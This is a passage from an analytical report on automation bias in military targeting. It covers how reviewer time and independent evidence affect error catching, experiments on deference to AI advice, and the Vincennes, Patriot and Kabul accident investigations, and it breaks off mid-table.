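How many errors a human review catches depends on the reviewer's evidence. Suppose a system proposes 1,000 targets and 50 of them are wrong. A reviewer with independent evidence, such as new drone video or a call to the informant's handler, might catch 80 percent of the errors and leave 10. A reviewer who has only the record the system used, and mostly defers to the system, might catch 20 percent and leave 40, though the paperwork would show that both reviewers checked every target.

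The independent reviewer will also reject some valid targets. If the reviewer rejects 5 percent of the 950 valid targets, the command misses about 48 of them. But if one wrongful strike is as bad as 19 missed targets, the 40 wrongful strikes prevented would have been as bad as 760 missed targets.

Adding signatures alone does not help much. A second independent reviewer who catches 80 percent of the remaining errors reduces the 10 to 2, but a second reader of the same record may catch none of the 40, because errors that survive a first reading tend not to be visible in the record. Talbert recommends that, where resources permit, the person who authorizes a strike should not be the one who located the target, and concedes that this takes staff and time. By this arithmetic, separating the two roles is most useful when the second person sees something the first did not.

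Consulting the system can make a person's decisions worse. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) models a person and an AI system that share some of their evidence, where the person treats the system's recommendation as independent. An officer would make this mistake by reading an informant's report and then taking a display that already includes it as separate confirmation. The recommendation still helps when the overlap is small, but when the overlap is moderate and the system is weak, double counting does more harm than the new information does good, and the person would decide better without the recommendation. This result is theoretical, but it fits a meta-analysis of 106 studies, cited in *READY or Not* (2026), in which people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two working alone.

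Review is also less effective when software narrows the options before a commander considers them, which Talbert calls a "triage trap." If a program has dropped the possibility that the warehouse is a bakery, the reviewer can only approve or refuse one proposal, with no competing explanation to compare it against.

### More targets, the same staff

Even good evidence is of little use to a reviewer who has no time to look at it. Ten reviewers who each work ten hours a day have 6,000 minutes a day between them. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, models checking as a search in which the chance of finding an error within V minutes is 1 − e^(−V/κ), where κ is the average time it takes to find one. The table uses illustrative values of 20 minutes for κ and 5 percent for the share of proposals that are wrong.

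| Proposals a day | Minutes for each | Errors caught | Wrong targets approved a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 60 | 95% | 0.2 |
| 200 | 30 | 78% | 2 |
| 400 | 15 | 53% | 9 |
| 1,000 | 6 | 26% | 37 |

When the number of proposals rises tenfold, wrong approvals rise about 150-fold, because there are more errors and each gets less attention. At 1,000 proposals a day, reviewers with independent evidence do barely better than the reviewer who had none. To keep catching 80 percent of errors, they would need 32 minutes per proposal, which would require about 54 staff.

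In Lijo's model, a command short of reviewers can reasonably stop checking a system only when the system's error rate is below κ divided by the extra loss from missing an error rather than repairing it. If the command treated a wrongful strike as a loss equal to just one year of a reviewer's working time, which most people would consider far too low, checking would be worthwhile until fewer than one proposal in 6,000 was wrong. To be 95 percent confident that a system met that standard, the command would need about 18,000 checked proposals in a row with no errors. It would also need to know the truth about each building, which it often never learns in targeting.

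In this model, too much trust does more harm than too little. A reviewer who believes errors are ten times rarer than they are loses nearly five times as much, counting missed errors, as one who believes they are ten times more common. But the overtrusting reviewer finishes sooner, so a headquarters that measures only speed will see an improvement. Lijo tested the prediction on an AI reviewer checking figures in financial briefs. When its instructions understated the error rate tenfold, it checked seven fewer of the nine figures than when it had the true rate, and it let an error through in 22.5 percent of briefs, up from none.

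### Why people rely on automation too much

Psychologists have several explanations for automation bias, which suggest different remedies. Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed the research in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) and most fully developed an explanation based on attention. People become complacent about an automated task when they also have manual tasks competing for their attention. An officer who is watching the warehouse, answering a radio and tracking a convoy will look least often at whatever the software seems to be handling. Removing some of the other tasks might help this officer more than teaching them about bias.

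People may also follow a recommendation to save effort, since doing so is quicker than working through the evidence and usually gives the same answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with suggestions from an AI system. They were less likely to correct its mistakes when correcting took extra work. Talbert similarly argues that approval becomes the default on a targeting screen if it takes one click and a challenge takes five. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists, notes that earlier findings on time pressure conflict, with some researchers finding that it increased dependence on automation and others that it reduced it.

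Responsibility can also spread so thinly that nobody feels it. The analyst expects the lawyer to catch a mistake, the lawyer assumes that the analyst already has, and both may count the software as another colleague who has looked. If three reviewers with separate evidence would each catch half of the errors, together they leave 12.5 percent. If each of them relaxes because of the other two and catches only 20 percent, they leave 51 percent, slightly more than one attentive reviewer working alone. (These figures are illustrative too.)

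The last explanation is authority. People may follow a machine because they think its analysis is better than their own, and in the experiment with 2,784 participants, those who viewed AI more favourably corrected it less. But authority can't be the full explanation, because the students in Skitka's flight simulator underrated their aid and still followed most of its wrong prompts. A lack of effort or attention explains their behaviour better than authority does.

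### When deference is rational

All four explanations assume that the person should have relied on the system less, which is often false. If a system is right in 95 percent of cases, an officer working alone is right in 80 percent, and the officer can't tell which cases the system gets wrong, the officer will be most accurate by following it every time. The officer will then accept all of its mistakes but still make a quarter as many errors as when working alone. Yet the usual definition of over-reliance, which *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) still uses, is accepting incorrect advice, so each of those mistakes would count as over-reliance.

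Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) propose a better test in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*. They look only at cases where the person and the system disagree, and compare how often the person follows the system with how often a rational decision-maker would, given the same information. A person who follows the system more often than the rational decision-maker is over-relying on it. Guo, Wu and colleagues separately measure the loss from following the system in the wrong cases, which they call discrimination loss.

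A system can be right in most of its disagreements with an officer and still be wrong in most of those where recent evidence casts doubt on its answer. For example, the two might disagree about 100 buildings, with the system right about 80 of them. Recent video casts doubt on the system's answer for 25 of the 100, and the officer is right about 15 of those 25.

| What the officer does | Times the officer follows the system | Correct decisions |
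|---|---|---|
| Follows the system unless the video casts doubt | 75 | 85 |
| Always follows the system | 100 | 80 |
| Follows it in 75 cases picked at random | 75 | 65 |
| Never follows it | 0 | 20 |

The officer who always follows the system over-relies on it, but gets only five decisions wrong as a result. The officer who follows it 75 times at random does much worse, despite having exactly the right level of reliance. Telling that officer to trust the system less would only add mistakes, because the officer isn't in the habit of looking at the video.

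The objection is right that officers who accept a system's mistakes are not necessarily biased, but it does less to justify a strike. A system that is right about 90 percent of the targets it proposes may be more accurate than any available officer, but if the threshold for a strike is 95 percent, the system's answer alone is not enough. Where an officer can do no better than defer, deferring is sensible, but the officer's review is not a safeguard and the command should not count it as one.

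Before calling a commander's reliance excessive, an investigator needs to know how often the system is right about targets of that kind and how well the commander would have done without it. The investigator also needs to know what other evidence was available, how long it would have taken to get, whether it was independent of what the system had used, and what the commander believed was at stake. Lijo discusses an experiment in which consultants who used AI on a task it handled badly worked faster and were wrong more often than those without it. The published results are consistent with the consultants trusting the AI too much, but also with their seeing that little was at stake and sensibly choosing not to check.

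The outcome of a strike does not prove whether the commander's trust in the display was justified. Suppose the display gives a 98.5 percent probability that the warehouse holds rockets, and the drone then shows patients queuing at the door. A commander who takes the display's figure at face value should still lower the probability to 82 percent. If the threshold for striking is 95 percent, a commander who strikes anyway has relied on the display too much, even if the building turns out to be full of rockets.

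## Experiments on whether people follow wrong advice about targets

To measure over-reliance, an experimenter has to know the right answer and make the aid wrong some of the time. Dzindolet and colleagues did this in 2001 with a task close to a soldier's. They asked 91 students to look for camouflaged soldiers in 226 slides of open country, with or without a computer aid that was right about 90, 75 or 60 percent of the time. At all three levels, the students followed the aid when it was wrong more than they ignored it when it was right.

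Kahn and colleagues quote a finding from Lyell and Coiera's 2016 review of automation bias research that people made significantly more automation bias errors with an aid that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. Someone who has seen an aid fail probably keeps checking it. Kahn and colleagues conclude that greater accuracy makes bias more likely, though consistency may matter as much as accuracy. More accurate aids also do not necessarily do more harm. For example, if people accept 80 percent of the mistakes of an aid that errs once in 100 cases, it misleads them 0.8 times per 100 cases. If they accept only 20 percent of the mistakes of an aid that errs 25 times in 100, it misleads them five times per 100.

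### Advice that people could not check

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, found very high rates of deference to a robot's advice. Their volunteers played a drone operator. In each of 12 rounds they saw eight aerial pictures for 0.65 seconds each, half marked with an enemy symbol and half with a civilian one. One picture then reappeared without its symbol, and the volunteer had to say which symbol it had carried. A robot gave its opinion, and the volunteer could change the answer before choosing whether to fire a missile. The robot had introduced itself as fallible, and the instructions warned that mistakes could kill children. The volunteers did not know that the robot's opinions were random. It disagreed with them half the time, whether or not they were right.

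| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 135, in a university laboratory | 423, online |
| Changed their identification when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Changed their decision to fire or hold when it disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |
| Accuracy before the robot's opinion | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Accuracy after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

The drop in accuracy applies only to rounds in which the robot disagreed with the person. People almost always kept their answer when the robot agreed, so accuracy over all rounds fell by about 9 percentage points in the first experiment and 12 in the second.

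The robot's appearance made little difference. A life-sized robot in the room had no more influence than one on a screen. In the second experiment, people changed their identification in 67.9 percent of disagreements with a humanlike robot and 65.1 percent of those with a plain machine that showed its answer in a text box. Of these, the text box most resembles a military display.

The online volunteers rated the robot's ability at the task at 3.78 out of 5 and their own at 2.85, so given those ratings they were right to defer to it. People who changed their answer had also been less sure of it, at about 50 on a 100-point scale, than people who kept theirs, at about 66. The volunteers' error was rating the robot so highly when they had never seen it proved right.

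The volunteers did have one clue to the robot's accuracy, which was how often it disagreed with them. If a volunteer is right 72 percent of the time and the robot is right with probability a, they agree in a share of rounds equal to 0.72a + 0.28(1 − a), which is one half only if a is one half. A volunteer who knew their own accuracy could therefore have worked out that a robot that disagreed half the time was guessing. But a volunteer who thought they were guessing would have learned nothing from this, because a guesser agrees half the time with any adviser, good or bad. The volunteers also got no feedback and had only 12 rounds from which to judge.

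Holbrook and colleagues say they did not intend the task to model how armed forces identify targets. It tests memory for a symbol that has disappeared, so volunteers who were in doubt could not look at it again. An officer who can reopen a target folder is better placed than the volunteers, but one who sees only a symbol and a score on a map may not be.

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, surveyed about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Japan. Participants judged whether a pictured aircraft belonged to their own forces or an adversary's, based on the shape of its wings and tail. They completed five practice rounds with feedback, then ten test rounds in which they had ten or seven seconds and part of the aircraft was hidden. They then received advice described as coming from either an AI algorithm or a human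 analyst, and could change their answer. Participants were told that the adviser had undergone "extensive testing and training" or was still undergoing it. In some rounds, they received no advice, for comparison. The advice was randomly correct or incorrect.

Horowitz and Kahn's main finding is that reliance on AI rises and then falls as people's background in AI increases, as measured by an index of knowledge, familiarity and experience. People with the lowest scores changed their answer 20 percent of the time after receiving the AI's advice. The figure rose to 25 percent for people with moderate scores and fell to 16 percent for those with the highest scores. Horowitz and Kahn explain this with the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it.

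The evidence for the falling end of the curve is weaker than it looks. Only 25 of the 9,016 respondents answered both knowledge questions correctly, so the sample included few experts. The headline figure of 16 percent applies only to a score of 1 on the index, but nobody scored above 0.9, where the published coefficients give about 19 percent. The drop among actual respondents is therefore smaller than in the headline figures. The shape may still be real, because the unadjusted rates also rise and then fall.

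The curve also counts every change of answer, including changes from wrong to right, so a person who switches 25 percent of the time may be using the advice better than one who switches 16 percent of the time. A result in the appendix is a better measure of calibration. When people who had done badly during practice changed an answer on the AI's advice, the change was for the better roughly half the time if they knew little about AI and nearly 70 percent of the time if they knew a lot. Knowledge of AI seems to have helped these people choose when to follow its advice.

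### Trainee officers who could see the evidence

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same aircraft test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They had invited all 529 cadets on a compulsory course, offering a tiny amount of course credit. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier nine-country survey who were 25 or younger and had been to university. To measure automation bias, they used only the easier rounds, in which the picture showed enough to check the advice.

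Cadets followed wrong advice from the AI in 3.9 percent of trials, compared with 9.0 percent for the public. These percentages understate how often people followed wrong advice when they received it. They are based on 516 cadet trials and 1,592 public ones, which is about the number of easy rounds in which the AI gave any advice, and only about half of that advice was wrong. When Kahn and colleagues fitted a statistical model to the wrong advice alone, the rates were 8.3 and 18.2 percent, with a margin of error of about 4 points for the cadets and 3 for the public.

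Even those figures include cases in which wrong advice misled nobody because it only confirmed a wrong first answer. The paper does not report how accurate first answers were in these rounds, but practice scores are a rough guide. During practice, cadets were right 77 percent of the time and the public 52 percent.

| Trials counted | Cadets misled | Public misled |
|---|---|---|
| All easy trials with AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
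| Those in which the advice was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Those in which the advice was wrong and the first answer right (estimate from practice scores) | about 11% | about 35% |

The cadets do better in every row. But "4 percent automation bias" and "11 percent automation bias" describe the same 20 mistakes, even though they would sound like different findings to an officer deciding whether to worry.

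The counting problem is worse for algorithm aversion, which the paper puts at 44.4 percent for cadets and 45.1 percent for the public. It defines aversion as rejecting correct advice, and counts anyone who did not switch answers as having rejected it. The paper describes a filter for advice that contradicted the first answer, but judging by the totals, the filter seems not to have been applied here. If the advice was correct in half of the 516 trials, the 229 "rejections" by cadets would make up nearly nine-tenths of those trials. Most of these were probably cadets who had the right answer, saw the AI agree and kept it, which is not aversion. Kahn and colleagues also warn that their measure cannot separate distrust of the system from confidence in one's first answer. The 45 percent figure therefore does not measure how often soldiers refuse good advice, and it can't show that aversion is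 more common than bias.

The public's practice score of 52 percent was barely better than chance, so many of them may have followed the advice because they had no idea what the aircraft was. The advice was right half the time, so someone who is right 52 percent of the time loses only 2 percentage points of accuracy by always following it, while someone who is right 77 percent of the time loses 27. The cadets' advantage remained after a statistical adjustment for practice scores, but five rounds per person is a crude measure of skill.

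Kahn and colleagues suggest that West Point's training explains the difference, but say they cannot prove it. In their adjusted comparison, background in AI made no significant difference to who followed wrong advice, which gives some reason to doubt the explanation. The academy also selects its cadets, who differ from the public in nationality and in their reasons for taking the test seriously, and the public took the test three years earlier. More of the public agreed than disagreed that AI is more accurate than people, while slightly more cadets disagreed than agreed, although cadets were more positive about AI's benefits.

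Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when they were told the adviser had been thoroughly tested, and made no significant distinction between AI and human advisers. Giving more weight to a tested system is reasonable, but in this experiment chance decided whether the advice was right, regardless of the description, and the cadets had no way to discover that. The result shows that the cadets responded to assurances about testing. This is useful if the assurances are true, but in a headquarters they often come from the people who bought or built the system.

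Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues (2026) got a different result again in a simulation for the Australian Army, reported in *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*. Officer trainees played a gunner controlling a remote weapon to protect a patrol. Each watched 12 video clips in which a stranger appeared and brought out an object, either a rifle or a camera in one series and a gun or a phone in the other. Recognition software displayed a correct label, an incorrect label or no label. The trainees' orders were to fire only on positive identification of hostile intent.

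In the first round, with 54 trainees, the labels had no significant effect. The experimenters suspected that the footage was too clear for anyone to need a label, so they darkened and blurred it and tested 27 more trainees. The labels still had no significant effect.

| Label on the screen | Correct decisions, clear footage | Correct decisions, blurred footage |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 78.6% | 69.4% |
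| None | 78.2% | 66.7% |
| Incorrect | 75.9% | 72.2% |

Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues conclude that some of the alarm and some of the optimism about such software are premature, at least in simple situations where people trust their own eyes. The study is too small to support much more than that. In the model for the blurred rifle-and-camera clips, one comparison gives an 87 percent chance of a correct decision with an incorrect label and 70 percent with no label. It is odd that decisions would be better with a wrong label, and the gap of nearly 18 points was not statistically significant. A study this imprecise could easily miss a real effect of ordinary size.

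The object in the stranger's hands mattered far more. With clear footage, military clothing and an incorrect label, the model gives a 94 percent chance of a correct decision if the stranger had a rifle, but only 32 percent if it was the camera, which had an unusual shape. This means the trainees shot about two-thirds of the people with cameras, or four-fifths when the footage was blurred. They were very confident in their decisions, even the wrong ones. An aid would be useful here, because a correct label reading "camera" might have saved some of these people. The analysis can't show whether it did, because the model assumes that a label has the same effect whatever the object.

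The Australian Army Research Centre's *Do AI-enabled decision support systems improve ethical choices on the battlefield* describes a different worry, that soldiers will take less care if they can blame a machine when things go wrong. A 20-minute session with no victims and no inquiry afterwards is a poor test of whether this happens.

### Approving a strike

The experiments in *Black Box Warfare*, by Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky, come closer to authorizing a deadly attack than aircraft identification tasks do. The paper appeared in the Journal of Conflict Resolution in July 2026, and its experiments involved 2,015 Israeli military personnel, many more than the American and Australian studies of trainees. The researchers built a detailed replica of a decision-support system used in military targeting. Participants considered proposed strikes, with the intelligence attributed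 either to the system or to human intelligence officers.

University of Haifa's *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. "Traditional" Decision-Making in Targeting Processes* sets out a plan to test whether decision-makers defer more to AI because it seems objective and efficient. Shereshevsky (2026) reports in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* that participants deferred less to AI. They were more willing to approve a strike when the intelligence came from people, especially when the expected collateral damage was high. He reports no evidence of automation bias and criticizes legal and ethical scholars for repeating, without testing it, the claim that commanders will rubber-stamp a machine's proposals. He stresses that this is a single study with clear limitations.

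The larger gap at high collateral damage has two possible explanations. Officers may trust machines less as the stakes rise, or their trust may stay the same while the standard of proof rises, as it should under the threshold rule. Suppose an officer thinks a target is 96 percent likely to be valid if it comes from a human analyst and 90 percent likely if it comes from software. If a wrongful strike is twice as bad as a missed target, the threshold is 67 percent and the officer approves both. If it is 19 times as bad, the threshold is 95 percent and the officer approves only the analyst's target. A small, constant difference in trust would then look like an aversion to machines that grows with the stakes.

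Features explaining the AI's recommendation reduced the aversion and led to more thoughtful evaluation, according to the abstract reproduced in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026). Shereshevsky writes that more detail eliminated the gap between the groups. Either way, some of the reluctance seems to have been a reaction to missing information rather than to machines. According to a reader's comment on Schneier on Security, the second experiment's scenarios included three items of source data that the first experiment's lacked. If the reduction comes from comparing these two experiments, other differences between them could explain part of it.

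Neither the abstract nor Shereshevsky's account mentions varying whether the recommended target was correct, which limits what the experiments can show about trust. In a hypothetical example, 70 percent of officers approve a strike based on human intelligence and 60 percent approve the same strike based on the system's intelligence. If the target is a rocket store, the second group rejects a valid strike more often. If it is a clinic, both groups approve the strike far too often, and the first group does worse. Approval rates alone can't distinguish these cases. "No automation bias" here means that officers did not favour software over people, but they could still have trusted both too much.

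The finding on explanations has the same gap. Extra detail made officers as willing to act on the machine's intelligence as on a person's, which is an improvement only if the intelligence was sound. If the three reports about the warehouse all trace back to one informant, listing them on the screen makes the case for a strike more persuasive without adding evidence. To show that explanations help, an experimenter would have to find that they raise approval of valid targets more than approval of wrong ones.

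Research on American forces has dealt mostly with attitudes. In 2025 Paul Lushenko published a conjoint experiment in which US officers judged hypothetical options that differed in several features at once, which allowed him to estimate how much each feature mattered. Kahn and colleagues say his work shows that some military groups trust AI in theory but are conservative about how it should be used and overseen. Brookings' *Trust but verify* reports that troops' willingness to work alongside AI depends on technical, operational and oversight considerations. It also cites a 2017 article by Jacquelyn Schneider and Julia Macdonald, who found that soldiers preferred crewed aircraft to drones when troops on the ground were under fire. Drone operators in particular disputed this finding.

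An army can learn from such surveys which systems its officers will object to, but the surveys don't test whether officers follow wrong advice about a target. As with Skitka's students, what officers say about a system may not match how they use it.

### Why the results differ

Much of the apparent conflict comes from experimenters counting different things.

| Participants | Decision | What the experimenters counted | Result |
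|---|---|---|---|
| Students and online volunteers | Had the picture carried an enemy or a civilian symbol? | Changed identifications after random disagreement | 58% and 67% |
| Adults in nine countries | Whose aircraft is it? | Changed answers after any AI advice, right or wrong | 16% to 25%, depending on AI background |
| West Point cadets | Whose aircraft is it? | Changes to a wrong answer, when the advice was wrong | 8%, against 18% for the public |
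| Australian officer trainees | Shoot or hold fire? | Correct decisions with each kind of label | No significant effect of labels |
| Israeli military personnel | Approve the strike? | Approval by source of intelligence | Lower for AI |

Some of these results can be compared on a common scale, the share of disagreements in which people changed their answer. According to the summary statistics in the cadet paper, cadets changed their answer after 14 percent of all the advice they got, from AI and human advisers together, and the public after 23 percent. Random advice contradicts a person half the time, so even if every change followed a disagreement, cadets gave way in no more than about 28 percent of disagreements and the public in no more than about 46 percent. Both are well below the 58 and 67 percent who gave way to the robot, so a real difference remains.

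The robot's partners may have given way more than the public because they were less confident, not because they were less skilled. On their own, they were right 65 to 72 percent of the time, compared with 52 percent for the public with aircraft. But their symbol had disappeared and they got no practice scores, so they may have felt less sure than they should have. People who had practised on the aircraft knew their scores, and those with higher scores tended to change their answers less. This would also fit the Australian result, since those trainees could watch the stranger for themselves and were confident in what they saw, rightly or not.

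The consequences of acting also matter. A cadet who calls an aircraft hostile harms no one, even in the scenario, but an Israeli officer who approves a strike is responsible for imagined deaths. Volunteers in the robot experiment were also reluctant to kill, since those who had first said "civilian" were less likely to change their minds than those who had first said "enemy". The same person can therefore be both reluctant and deferential. An officer may be slow to approve any strike a machine proposes but quick to accept its report that a building is empty, and approval rates measure only the reluctance.

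None of the recent experiments that recorded whether people changed their answers used an aid that was usually right. The aircraft advice and the robot's opinions were no better than chance, unlike the aids in Dzindolet's and Skitka's experiments. If Lyell and Coiera are right that steady accuracy leads to automation bias, the low rate among cadets may not predict what they would do after a month with a good system. The cadets received wrong advice about half the time, whereas an officer using software that is right 95 percent of the time would see 19 sound proposals for every wrong one, which would encourage the habit of agreeing. But an officer may also learn from colleagues where a system fails, which these volunteers could not do.

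Researchers have paid very little attention to errors of omission. Kahn and colleagues say that their design could not detect them, because people who received no advice had no chance to revise their answer. The Australian clips without labels are the closest to a test, but the labels came and went at random, so trainees had no reason to develop the expectation that makes omissions dangerous, which is that the software will point things out. Skitka's experiment did test for omissions, but none of these studies repeated that test with soldiers.

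All of these tasks are also far simpler than a commander's. Participants judged a picture, a clip or a short scenario. They usually worked alone and judged about a dozen of these in a session. A commander may have to approve a long list of fused targets, nearly all of them correct, while staff wait and without seeing the original reports. An experiment that reproduced those conditions would need up to about 100 wrong targets to estimate the share that officers approve to within 10 percentage points. If 5 percent of proposals were wrong, officers would have to review up to about 2,000 proposals, which would take 200 hours at six minutes each.

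Such an experiment would also need to test people together. Kahn and colleagues point out that standing orders may tell personnel to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants. An officer who obeyed would approve the same wrong targets as an officer biased toward the algorithm, but the fault would lie with whoever wrote the orders. Testing officers one at a time would never reveal this. Kahn and colleagues propose laboratory experiments with whole teams.

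## What earlier accident investigations found: Vincennes, Patriot and Kabul

Accident investigators study whole teams making decisions under real threat, which the experiments left out. Three American errors are worth comparing because the people involved relied on machines to different degrees. In 1988 the crew of the warship Vincennes believed one another about an aircraft's altitude, even though their radar system had it right. In 2003 a Patriot missile crew believed their computer when it mislabeled an aircraft. In Kabul in 2021, analysts misread a drone's video, and no AI had recommended the target.

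### USS Vincennes, 1988

On 3 July 1988 the US Navy cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off 27 minutes late from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that military aircraft also used. Vincennes carried the Aegis combat system, which tracks aircraft by radar and combines the tracks with other information on shared displays. Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the official inquiry, the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988). His team compared the ship's data tapes with what the crew had reported.

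| | What Aegis recorded | What the crew reported |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude | Climbing throughout, to 13,500 feet at impact | 7,800 feet and descending |
| Speed | About 380 knots | 445 knots |
| Transponder reply | Mode III only, which civilian aircraft use | Mode II, a military reply associated with Iranian F-14 fighters |

The recorded track of the airliner was correct, but the F-14 identification probably began with a real signal on one of the ship's own instruments. Later accounts often simplify this to a correct machine and a mistaken crew, as Time's *Blaming Men, Not Machines* did when the findings leaked. As the airliner left Bandar Abbas, the identification supervisor selected it on a separate transponder readout and left it selected for almost 90 seconds. The readout did not follow the aircraft automatically, so it kept receiving signals from near the airfield. Atmospheric conditions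 were carrying signals unusually far that day, and the readout probably picked up a military aircraft on the ground. The supervisor announced a possible F-14. According to the inquiry, another crew member then attached that label to the track on the large shared screen, although *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (Crootof, 2026) says that Aegis mislabelled the airliner.

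The large screens could not show altitude as it changed. Captain Will Rogers was watching the gunboats and relied on his senior air-warfare officer for the rest. That officer passed on reports that the aircraft was descending without checking the readout in front of him, which would have shown it climbing. The officer testified that "data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people". Three others supported the petty officer who reported the descent, but it is unclear whether they reached that conclusion independently. One officer called out that the aircraft might be an airliner, and Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge it.

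Fogarty concluded that Rogers might not have fired if he had used only the system's data. Crootof calls automation bias a primary cause of the shootdown, but the term fits this crew poorly, since they neglected an accurate display and trusted their colleagues. It better fits the captain of the frigate Sides, whose ship was tracking the same aircraft and who judged it to be an airliner. Cox (2018), in *The Fog of War*, reports that he kept this to himself because he assumed Vincennes had a better picture. The admiral who approved the engagement by radio also had confidence in Rogers and in Aegis, and had no live data link to check the ship's reports.

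Investigators still disagree about why the crew reported a descent. Navy medical specialists suggested to Fogarty that the petty officer, under stress and sure that he was tracking an F-14, had unconsciously fitted the data to that belief. Dotterway (1992), in *Systematic Analysis of Complex Dynamic Systems*, supports Rogers's explanation that a reused track number misled the crew. Vincennes first numbered the airliner 4474. Sides reported the same aircraft as 4131, and Aegis merged the two tracks under 4131 without alerting anyone. Another ship then gave the number 4474 to an American jet descending over the Gulf of Oman. Rogers recalled asking what 4474 was doing, and somebody apparently keyed in the old number and read out the jet's movements.

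The tapes partly support this. About two minutes before the missiles left the ship, an operator called up 4474 for five seconds and would have seen an aircraft 110 nautical miles away flying at 448 knots, which is close to the speed the crew reported and well above the airliner's. But Rogers had an interest in this explanation, and one brief look at the wrong track does not explain why a petty officer kept reporting lower altitudes as the airliner approached. Both explanations may be partly right. If the track numbers did mislead the crew, "the system was right" is a poor summary, because Aegis displayed correct data about the wrong aircraft.

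Two senior officers who reviewed the inquiry disagreed about how much the altitude mattered. General George Crist of US Central Command thought the last report of a descent may have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought it was unlikely to have been decisive, because an unidentified aircraft was still heading for the ship and ignoring its warnings. However, the silence was weak evidence of hostile intent, because an airline pilot may not have known the warnings were for him. Some went out on a military frequency and addressed an "Iranian F-14", and the International Civil Aviation Organization found that only one challenge was specifically coded for the airliner, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Assails World Body's Ruling on Airbus Downing*.

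### The Patriot shootdowns, 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, Patriot air-defence missiles shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three people, according to the US Army. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarizes the British board of inquiry into the loss of the Tornado. The aircraft was descending towards its base in Kuwait when the Patriot system classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The system's criteria were very broad because they covered the many such missiles in use around the world, and the Tornado's descent met them. The board thought the criteria should have reflected the known threat from Iraq.

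An electronic "friend or foe" signal should have prevented the mistake. The battery could send an encrypted query, but the Tornado did not respond, most likely because a power failure had disabled its equipment without triggering a cockpit warning. All coalition aircraft also used an unencrypted code, but the battery had not loaded the codes for it, possibly because its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The crew had only a radio relay through a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider air picture.

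The computer also used the lack of a reply as one of its criteria for identifying a missile. So when the crew queried the aircraft and got no answer, the silence added little to the evidence from the symbol on their screen. Anyone who treated the symbol and the silence as separate reasons to fire would have counted one equipment fault twice.

The crew had about a minute to decide. The board found that Patriot crews were trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and that this crew's training had not focused on identifying false alarms. If the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed. But they could not know that, and if the missile had been real, waiting might have killed them. They followed their rules of engagement, and they trusted the label too much because the army had taught them to trust the system.

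American reviewers found similar problems. Some of the skills needed to keep track of other aircraft had weakened during 12 years of training mainly against ballistic missiles, according to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003). SpaceNews reported that the Defense Science Board (2005), a Pentagon advisory panel, concluded that Patriot had too much autonomy and that its operators should have had a larger part in choosing targets. The panel also found that the identification systems performed poorly and that the military could not combine Patriot's radar data with data from other sensors. More fusion might have helped, because another sensor could have followed the Tornado back from Iraq. The panel called the identification problem "not exactly a surprise", as quoted in Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq*,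 and was puzzled that nobody had properly fixed it.

Horowitz and Kahn, who cite John Hawley's *Patriot Wars* (2017) among their sources, describe both shootdowns as a cascade of human and machine failures. An automated aid made the first error, and an established habit of defaulting to the automatic settings helped the error go uncorrected. Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone* reports that Major General Michael Vane, then head of the Army's air defence branch, worried about the crews' "unwarranted trust in automation" and asked for a study of their performance. Such trust was only part of what went wrong with the Tornado. The British board listed eight contributory factors, and even a more sceptical crew would have had no reply from the aircraft and no wider picture to check.

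### The Kabul drone strike, 2021

On 29 August 2021, three days after a suicide bombing at Kabul airport, an American drone strike on a car killed ten civilians. Crootof notes that seven of them were children. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid organization. Analysts were looking for a white Toyota Corolla that they believed an attacker would use, and they followed Ahmadi's for about eight hours. They mistook his ordinary errands for preparations for an attack and water containers for explosives.

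Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force inspector general, reviewed the strike and blamed mistakes in carrying it out, poor communication and confirmation bias, the tendency to interpret facts in line with what one already believes or wants. Crootof reaches the same conclusion about the operators in this strike and in the 2015 attack on a medical facility in Afghanistan, which killed at least 42 people.

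Eight hours of video could have strengthened the analysts' false belief instead of correcting it, because a small bias in each judgement can produce near certainty by the end of a day. As an invented example, suppose they start with odds of 1 to 20 that the driver is a bomber and then see ten ambiguous acts, such as loading containers into the car. If they treat each act as twice as likely from a bomber as from anyone else, the odds rise to 51 to 1, or 98 percent. If each act is really 1.1 times as likely from a bomber, because aid workers load containers too, the odds should reach only 0.13 to 1, or about 11 percent.

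These analysts became this confident even though software had not picked out the car. If it had, investigators might well have blamed automation bias for the same behaviour.

### What accident reports can and cannot show

| | Vincennes | Tornado | Kabul |
|---|---|---|---|
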